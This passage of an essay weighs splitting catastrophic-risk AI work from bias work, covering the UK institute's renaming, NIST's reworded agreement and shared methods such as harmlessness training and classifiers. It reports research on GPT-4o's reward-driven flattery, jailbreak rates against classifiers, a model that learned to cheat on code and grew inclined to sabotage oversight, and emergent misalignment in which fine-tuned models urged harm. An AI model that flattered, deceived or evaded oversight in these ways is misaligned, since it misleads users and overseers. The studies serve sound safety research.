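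The timing made all of this look worse. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance had said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that Britain was following President Trump's lead. Meyer was wrong to think the institute had stopped looking at loss of control, since Kyle's letter to Onwurah said the government must not ignore risks that come from the models themselves.

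### New wording in the American agreements

The US centre belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The centre worked with a consortium of outside organisations that had about 200 industry partners at its launch in 2024. In early March 2025 NIST sent the members a revised research agreement.

Wired obtained the rewritten agreement that NIST asks partners to sign, and EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reprinted its report. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and added a request that they give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It had also removed mention of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic material. Biometric Update described the change as an instruction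 to scientists to remove the three terms from their objectives. Wired's account is narrower, because rewriting the agreement is different from forbidding partners to use the terms in their own papers.

The agreement dropped mention of both safety and fairness, so it was not the separation that people worried about catastrophic risk have in mind, which would keep safety and leave fairness to others. It also kept the US centre in disputes about bias by replacing one political side's concern about bias with the other's.

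### Who asked, and when the reasons appeared

Five questions help to tell a considered change from capitulation:

- Who asked for it?
- Did anyone give reasons for it before the pressure came?
- Did the dropped work find a funded home?
- Did the research itself change?
- May staff still publish on the dropped subject?

In the American case, the request fairly clearly came from the top of NIST's own government. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) points out that the new language echoes a January 2025 executive order in which Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST is part of the executive branch.

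In Britain, Kyle made the decision, and neither his statement nor his letter mentions an American request. Meyer's argument rests on timing and resemblance. The words "freedom of speech" are another clue, because Kyle was ruling out a role in policing speech that the institute's four testing priorities of 2023 had never given it. The most likely audience is people who regard research on misinformation as censorship, a common view among American conservatives, but Britain has such critics too. A minister may also try to please a foreign government that has asked for nothing, which is still a kind of capitulation but leaves no written request as evidence.

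The British government has a better case than it made for itself, because it had argued for dividing the work more than a year before Trump returned to office. In its introduction to the November 2023 summit, it said that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered, but that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to address them. That argument applied to a two-day summit, though, and that same month ministers included bias in the institute's remit despite knowing the case for leaving it out. Kyle could have explained why the balance had shifted, for example because models had become more dangerous or because the institute lacked the staff to cover everything. In his letter, he did mention a clear rise in capabilities relevant to national security, which is a reason to do more on security. On bias, he appealed to public expectations and said that the department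 was dealing with the subject elsewhere, but he did not explain why the institute could no longer cover it as well.

The revised American agreement has no such history. People had argued before 2025 for a narrower meaning of "AI safety", but nobody who wanted work on catastrophic risk to continue had proposed deleting the term.

### Whether the dropped work found a home

A claim that another team will take care of a subject is fairly easy to check. Kyle named two places where work on bias would continue. The first was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, gave just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, soon after Kyle's letter, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). For comparison, a fund for AI alignment research that the UK institute runs with partners had reached £27 million by February 2026.

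One project team gave nine language models sets of nearly identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups, and asked the models to rank the candidates. The models showed racial and gender bias, which varied with the job. One model favoured women for a post in human resources and men for a post in software engineering. The team then released an open-source toolkit for testing recruitment software. The government paid for this work, which is close to what the 2023 remit described under "biased outputs", but the letter mentioned no further funding for it.

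The government's main team for AI assurance had been the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. On 22 January 2025, three weeks before the Munich speech, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that other parts of the department would absorb it.

When an MP or peer later asked where the work had gone, a minister, Ian Murray, said that public-sector work on responsible AI had moved to the Government Digital Service, assurance to the AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes to a digital inclusion team (Murray, 2025, *Innovation*). His list didn't include bias. Asked in a further question how many people now did equivalent work, Murray said that the unit had had about 33 full-time staff in early 2024 and that the department had since disbanded it as a separate directorate (Murray,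 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). He gave no current figure and said nothing in the Government Digital Service was directly equivalent.

So some British work on bias did continue elsewhere, but no one can say how much, and it was not a main task for any team in the department. The department closed in July 2026 (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026). Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reviewed the protection of people's rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), credits the government with important steps on some risks, especially to national security. But it calls the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators involved.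 Birtwistle's doubt about whether a plan remained was reasonable.

The United States did not move the work to another part of government. In July 2025, the White House was planning to remove references to diversity and related subjects from federal guidelines on AI safety as well (Michigan Public, 2025). A government that wanted a better division of labour would have kept the subject in at least one of these places.

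### Whether the research and the publishing changed

Hogarth's defence is strongest on the research. The AI Security Institute has published nearly a hundred blog posts since February 2024, about a quarter of them before the renaming. None has bias or discrimination in its title or summary. In May 2024, for instance, the institute reported tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, of agents and of safeguards. Titles and summaries are a rough guide, since a post about general methods may include a test for bias, but they suggest that the subject was never a large part of the institute's published work.

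The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists the risks the institute planned to study after it was renamed. The table compares that agenda and the institute's later posts with its 2023 remit.

| Subject in the 2023 remit | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept |
| Strength of safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, under "autonomous systems" |
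| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept, under "human influence" |
| Misinformation and democracy | Partly kept, including a 2025 study of chatbots and voters |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Not among the agenda's six risk areas |

The institute's grants narrowed more visibly. Before the renaming, according to Meyer, it invited applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first fund under the new name as being for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human control.

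If the institute had done little work on bias, as this defence holds, the renaming ended little research, but ministers also had no practical need to announce that the work would stop. The sentence about bias and freedom of speech had more effect on its readers than on the institute's research.

The last question, about publishing, is the hardest to answer from outside. Kyle's statement and letter describe what the institute will focus on and contain no ban. Its staff have since published on chatbots and voters, persuasion, and models' tendency to flatter users. The department released the findings about biased CV rankings in December 2025, ten months after the renaming, so British officials could evidently still publish on the subject. A paper on discrimination from the institute's own researchers, or a credible account of a manager blocking one, would be better evidence.

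Most of the American members were outside organisations, and Wired reports nothing that would stop them from publishing their own work. Informal pressure may matter more than any rule. A researcher who hopes to work with a federal agency and sees that it has deleted "AI fairness" from the skills it wants may leave the phrase out of the next proposal without being asked.

Money and staffing should count for more than motives in these tests, because they are harder to fake. Motives are hard to prove, and a change may be sensible even if a hostile politician suggested it first. On this evidence, the British change narrowed the institute's work in a real but modest way. There was a reason for it that ministers could have given but didn't, and the work left out was poorly provided for. The American rewording looks much more like capitulation, because it followed a president's order and dropped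 the word "safety" too.

### What the appearance costs

If a body narrows its remit for good reasons, but does so in the week when a powerful critic demands it, its staff, partners and opponents can't see those reasons. They will act on the order of events instead.

Staff may wonder which subject will be dropped next. The UK institute still studies persuasion and misinformation, and a researcher on that team might reasonably ask whether another minister will find those subjects embarrassing too. These researchers can often earn more at an AI company, and part of what a public body offers them is the freedom to follow the evidence.

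NIST's partners need to believe its results. Companies accept its measurements even when they favour a competitor, because they see the agency as neutral. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation, and that the directive on ideological bias raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape its evaluations. If politicians can choose the agency's vocabulary, a company with a bad test result can suggest that they also chose the result.

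The public may lose trust in more than one institution. Birtwistle mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn people against AI in general. That would be a problem for a government that justified the renaming partly as a way to raise confidence in AI.

Opponents may conclude that pressure works. If they believe that a few weeks of hostile attention got one subject removed, they can try again with little effort, even if the attention had nothing to do with the decision. Some critics want one specific thing and will stop when they get it, but others object to the whole enterprise and will treat a concession as a sign of where to push.

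The American record fits the second pattern, but it doesn't prove that conceding made matters worse. On 7 March 2025, around the time that NIST sent out the new agreement, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, requested all documents from the US centre and its consortium between January 2023 and 20 January 2025 that contained "misinformation", "harmful bias" or similar terms. The group may well not have seen the new wording, but its request shows that a body can't protect itself by changing only its current language, because anyone can search the old files. The administration's demands also grew between March and July, when Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, though he might have done so whatever NIST's agreement said.

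A body that does want to specialise can avoid some of this damage. It can publish its reasons at a politically quiet time, admit that it used to cover the subject, and name the team that will take over and the budget that team will have. It can also refrain from disparaging the work, since narrowing a remit doesn't require it.

### When refusing may cost more

NIST officials had to choose at a difficult time. On 20 February 2025, Fortune (2025) described reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees, and called the US centre "effectively done for", though it survived under another name. A manager facing those cuts might decide that giving up three phrases in an agreement was worth it to keep a team that could test models for help with biological weapons. Such teams take a long time to assemble, and a model released while nobody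 is testing can't be recalled if its weights are public.

Nobody has shown that the rewording saved it. The administration may have wanted a testing body for its own reasons, such as to compare American models with Chinese ones. But the manager could not have known that in March, and it is easy for an outsider to recommend defiance when other people's jobs and a programme are at stake.

It is also strange to call it "capitulation" when a civil servant follows a lawful instruction. Voters choose governments partly to change what public bodies do, and both Kyle and Trump were entitled to set priorities. The accusation is more serious against a charity, university or research group, which has more room to refuse because no minister can order it to rewrite its mission. However, a large funder may have almost as much power over such a body as a minister has over an agency.

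The argument that a body must make concessions to survive can be used to excuse anything if the threat is large enough. It holds only for concessions that leave the body's main task intact. Changing a name usually leaves it intact, and so can handing a subject to another team that has the money to pursue it, but altering or hiding test results does not. If officials told a testing body to soften a finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be better to refuse and risk closure, because companies and ministers would otherwise keep relying on its findings when they were no longer reliable.

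## Technical methods that serve both kinds of work

An organization that leaves bias or offensive content to others still has to test models, and AI companies still have to train them. Many testing and training methods work on several kinds of harm at once. Separation could therefore make people who work on catastrophic risk lose findings, data and software they would otherwise have used, which is less visible than losing allies or reputation. How much they would lose depends on whether they divide the methods themselves or only the names and teams.

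### Harmlessness training

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any prompt, including a request for a racist joke or for instructions to make a nerve agent. Harmlessness training teaches the model to avoid giving harmful answers. In the usual version, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

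Many of these methods came from people concerned about loss of control. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, and the researchers hoped the approach would help with other goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots helpful and polite, and to stop them from producing slurs or instructions for weapons.

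Written principles have since replaced some of the human choices. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model compares answers against a list of principles, so people don't have to label every harmful answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company's main reasoning models go further by learning its safety policies directly and reasoning about what is safe.

One training process can thus cover insults, self-harm and weapons, and its weaknesses affect all three. Someone has to decide whose judgements count. AI ethics researchers have studied how to collect values from people who disagree, and safety researchers have studied how to make a model act on the values it learns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* calls this shared interest perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields' methods. A catastrophic-risk team still faces the problem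 if it drops fairness from its remit. If all the people judging answers miss the same thing, the reward model will probably miss it too, whether it is an insult in a dialect they don't speak or a confident but false claim about chemistry.

### The GPT-4o flattery failure

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and encouraged people to act on their anger or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

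In an account published in early May, OpenAI traced the flattery in a ChatGPT update to training, although flattery looks like a problem of conversation and user welfare, far from bioweapons. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Together, the update's changes had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

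People who work on loss of control have worried for years about this kind of failure, in which developers reward something they can measure and the model learns to produce that instead of what they wanted. The damage in April was limited because anyone could see the flattery. A more capable model that had learned to please its evaluators on work they couldn't check would be much harder to catch. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) list sycophancy, the technical term for such flattery, as one way training can generalise to undesired behaviour after release. They also trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although it didn't become malicious in general.

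The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests and done well in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and relied on the favorable results. A team responsible only for weapons and loss of control might well have had no such test either. But OpenAI missed the problem even though it worked on all these subjects, so combining them in one organization doesn't guarantee that it will catch such problems.

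### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that checks a user's input, the main model's output, or both, and flags or blocks harmful material. The method is familiar from content moderation. People label thousands of examples as allowed or forbidden, and the classifier learns the rule from the labels. This works well, but the classifier is slow to update because a new policy requires new labels and new training.

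Anthropic adapted the idea to requests about weapons. Its staff wrote rules for what its model Claude should help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it should refuse, such as making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons agents. They then used the rules to generate artificial training examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests.

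Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for the next two versions. The earlier one cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it in more than 1,700 hours of work and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many dangerous questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, describes tests with eight such questions, in which no attack drew answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

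Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A "probe" screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a stronger classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it generates text, so it needs very little extra compute. Anthropic's engineers could build it because other researchers had studied how to read those numbers.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for a wider range of harms. Its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, checks whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. It blocks forbidden pictures and videos as the company's generators produce them. Small, fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews them. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of reasoning. The public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, accepts any policy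 a developer writes, so a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating.

Defences against bioweapons use much the same tools as defences against abusive pictures, so an improvement in one can help the other. Catastrophic-risk teams also have a reason to care about general harmlessness training, because a classifier protects only the conversations it covers. In other conversations, preventing harm depends more on the model's own training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its exchanges with contractors.

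### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is especially useful for models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can run one on their own computer without the company's classifiers.

OpenAI filtered some harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, which it released with open weights in August 2025 and later adapted into gpt-oss-safeguard. Filtering is likely to work less well against hacking, which draws on general programming skill that developers want their models to have.

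AI ethics researchers do the same kind of sorting when they look through training data for illegal and abusive content and for copyrighted work. Both fields also need to know where data came from. A fairness researcher can use a record of a dataset's sources to find out whose photographs are in it, and a security researcher can use the same record to check whether a stranger could have tampered with the data.

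Checking examples one at a time isn't enough, however. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Every example showed good behaviour in its own setting, so a filter for bad examples would have found none, but the models carried that behaviour into settings where it was wrong. The paper reports that failures on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Failures on privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The tests that exposed the problem were about fairness and privacy, but alignment researchers also study how behaviour spreads to the wrong context.

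### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that different harms can share a cause inside a model was found by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, were studying in 2024 how much language models can report about themselves. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described their own decisions as bold. Next, the team fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes.

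Researchers collected 6,000 examples, each pairing a programming request, such as a function to copy a file, with an answer that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). That was expected, but when the researchers asked the model to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself only 40 for alignment, so they decided to investigate further.

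The researchers asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for, what philosophical thoughts it had, and what a user should do about a husband she was fed up with. In some answers, it said that it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it, that AIs should enslave humans, or that the wife should poison her husband. Other answers praised the Nazis. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model, and the rate on a larger set was 5.9%. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

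In a control experiment, the team fine-tuned another model on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that the code was for teaching or research. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the misalignment. A loss of refusals can't fully explain it either, because models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code.

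Other groups soon got the same effect from other data. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and prepared correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o misaligned across 44 test prompts on subjects from hangovers to ruling the world, and the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

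These conditions are artificial, since nobody trains a commercial model on 6,000 pieces of deliberately bad advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned. They still think it could happen in practice through careless data collection, deliberate data poisoning by an outsider, or rewards for work whose errors the developers can't detect.

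### The "toxic persona" and other internal features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each list into a few "features" from a large catalogue, in this case one of 2.1 million. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly.

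The researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model to see whether its answers got worse. From the features with the strongest effect, they chose ten that could also make misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech, particularly quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, while subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features represent sarcasm or satire. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the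 characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways.

This feature relates to toxic speech, which content moderators spend much of their time detecting. It also helps control whether a model talks about dominating humanity. It can serve as an early warning, because it was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the usual test still showed no misalignment. Repair also worked across subjects. About 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model almost back to normal, and a similar number of examples of good health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

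Researchers disagree about why bad fine-tuning makes models broadly misaligned. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that it erodes earlier harmlessness training, so the model returns to how it behaved before that training. In his tests, the fine-tuned model and the one without harmlessness training gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became broadly misaligned only after the same fine-tuning. Erosion alone doesn't explain that result well.

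*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another proposal, that "be bad in general" is an easier and more stable lesson for a model to learn than "be bad only at this task". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea of a shared character. It reports that a common component lay behind four unrelated subjects, and that removing it from the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. However, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between differently trained models, and they argue that the effect is quite unlike a change of persona.

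Whether there is a persona matters for repairs, because a fix aimed at a persona will fail if there isn't one. It matters less for deciding if the two kinds of work should be separate. That depends on whether bad behaviour spreads from one kind of harm to another.

### Whether harms divide by type inside a model

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the few model weights that contribute most to one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, and set them to zero. These weights made up at most about 0.001% of the model. The change also sharply reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

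Harmlessness training seems to have helped separate the weights for harmful answers from those for useful ones. Orgad and colleagues followed one model through its development and found that the two became easier to separate as training went on, especially after preference training. So a company that trains a model against hate speech and malware together may be giving it a common mechanism for both. Emergent misalignment depends on a different small set of weights, which in most cases also works across subjects.

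The widest survey of how the damage spreads is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and asked about 400 questions on each of eight behaviours, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. Their measure compares the rise in bad answers with the most it could have risen:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

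If a model gave bad answers 10% of the time before and 40% after, the shift is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer became bad. The table gives the average shifts for four of the behaviours. "Weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Deception | Discrimination | Abusive content | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
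| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first six models, discrimination, abuse and deception all rose after training on bad answers about other subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, the models barely changed, so the bad answers were responsible. Deception and discrimination got worse in the same models, although many people worried about loss of control care greatly about deception and consider discrimination another field's responsibility.

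The last column supports the other side of the argument, since answers about weapons changed least, and in most models hardly at all. The two newest models also changed much less than the rest, although deception still rose a good deal in Gemma-4-31B. It is too early to say that newer models are immune, because fine-tuning changed only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. Some of Ministral's high scores may also be due to lost ability, since its results on general tests fell by almost seven points.

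Given these experiments, it is risky to plan a model's training as if each harm could be handled separately. Changing how a model handles code or medical advice may also change how it treats women or whether it lies. The experiments give less reason to think that testing for weapons knowledge depends on work on bias, because a model that behaves well can still contain detailed information about pathogens.

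### Audits and documentation

Some of the most widely used tools for governing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) began in fairness research. In the late 2010s, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their colleagues proposed datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records how a dataset was made, who is in it and what it is suitable for. A model card describes what a model is meant to do and how well it works for different groups of people, so that readers can see if it works badly for one group despite good average results.

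AI companies now publish longer "system cards" with their main models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and deception as well as bias. SB 53's duty to publish rests on the same idea, that outsiders can't criticise tests nobody has written down. Safety researchers have added their own formats, such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

Audits of biased systems and experiments on misalignment also both work by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. The British team that tested recruitment gave models nearly identical CVs under different names. The control experiment for emergent misalignment used identical code with different requests. In each case, the researchers could attribute a change in the result to what they had changed. Someone who has spent years designing fair comparisons between job applicants has skills that a misalignment team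 could use.

Methods for explaining a model's decisions also came from both fields. Fairness researchers wanted a rejected loan applicant to learn what would have changed the outcome, while safety researchers wanted to know what a model was computing. Both now use autoencoders, the type of network used in the toxic persona finding. In AI ethics, autoencoders help find bias in how a model represents people.

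### Where the work needs specialists

Even with shared methods, one team cannot do everything. A specialist in hiring discrimination, for example, could not have written or checked the questions in DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI built with the US centre and released in October 2026. The 600 questions are about ordinary chemical procedures that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Experts wrote all of them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

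The researchers tested about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. General harmlessness training had evidently not taught these models to weigh risk against benefit, and discovering this required questions written by chemists.

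Scale kept the questions private because models learn from published tests and then score well without being safer or more capable. Publishing a weapons test would also give people who might misuse it a detailed list of what the examiner considers dangerous. Leaks are especially damaging to tests for deception, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. This secrecy conflicts with practice in AI ethics, where an audit carries more weight if it is public and the people affected can check it. A joint team would have to decide whether to publish each test, while separate teams can follow different rules.

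General tests can also miss the behaviour that a specialist is looking for. Domingues and colleagues found that the original test questions for emergent misalignment predict changes in abusive content fairly well but changes in deception poorly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which two common repairs, mixing in good data and fine-tuning on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place on prompts like those in the original training.

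Broad refusal training also has drawbacks. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers, the models became more cautious overall and refused more harmless questions about money. Harmful and harmless questions are particularly hard to tell apart in biology, because a question about how a virus spreads may come from someone making a vaccine. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). It has also strengthened the safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could have both harmful and legitimate uses (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). Each restriction will stop some legitimate work. Judging how much is acceptable requires biologists,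 and a team whose main experience is with insults would probably block too much or too little.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples of one harm can still beat its general policy-reading classifier, and it suggests building a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

### Dividing names, teams or methods

An organization loses no technical knowledge when it changes its name. A test of how accurately a model answers questions about nerve agents gives the same result whether the organization running it has "Safety" or "Security" in its name.

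Separating the teams does little harm if they share tools and results. OpenAI's handling of biology and self-harm is a workable example, with a first filter for each subject and a shared reviewing system after it. Training is harder to separate because all the teams' changes end up in the same set of weights. Someone has to run every team's tests on the finished model and have the authority to block its release. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics looked good.

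Dividing the methods would lose the most. A catastrophic-risk group would do this if it stopped reading work on bias, declined to use content-moderation tools, or removed discrimination and abuse from the tests it runs after each change to a model. The insecure-code data in the study by Domingues and colleagues shows how removing those tests can hide a problem. Averaged over the eight models, the standard eight questions for emergent misalignment gave a rate of 0.00, while the discrimination questions showed a shift of 0.18. A team that had dropped the discrimination questions would have had less reason to suspect that the training had changed anything beyond code.

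The loss would depend on what an organization does. A public body that only tests finished models can leave discrimination to others and still measure weapons knowledge well. It would miss more if it also studied why training goes wrong, as the UK institute does through the alignment research it funds. A company that trains models would take the largest risk, because its next round of training could bring back a harm it had stopped measuring.

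## The charge that present harms are being discarded

Critics in AI ethics say that separating catastrophic-risk work from AI ethics and content harms means giving up on people whom AI systems are already hurting. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing the uneven error rates of face-analysis software, calls these people "the excoded". The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) names three of them, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police wrongly arrested because of AI.

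The charge combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### Attention, money, justice and control

The best-known form of this charge is the distraction claim, that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. It spread in the summer of 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", it said, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna (2023) and the linguist Emily Bender called for regulation based on research into real harms rather than on "glorified press releases".

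Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules written for superintelligence may also suit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models make sense if the fear is a runaway system, but they could hinder transparency or help a monopoly.

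Supporters of the distraction claim often add that talk of extinction suits technology companies. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, both wanted less of it, which is odd if such talk is so useful to their companies. Clegg said that current problems deserve our full attention, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

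Richards and colleagues make the related claim that money has to go to whatever society treats as a priority. People and careers matter too, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that has attracted "large infusions of capital" and sustains itself partly through web forums and career advice.

The claim about justice could hold even if no attention or money moved away from present harms. Buolamwini told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the "x-risk" she worries about is the risk of being excoded, including by AI systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *OpenAI’s chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, objects that a focus on controlling future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon", which leaves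 people who are owed a remedy now waiting for it.

Finally, some critics object to who sets the priorities. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They oppose the effort to build human-level AI, as do many people worried about extinction. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, with safety protocols for each, and much of the catastrophic-risk field would be relieved if companies agreed to this.

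### What frightening headlines did to readers

The most careful evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

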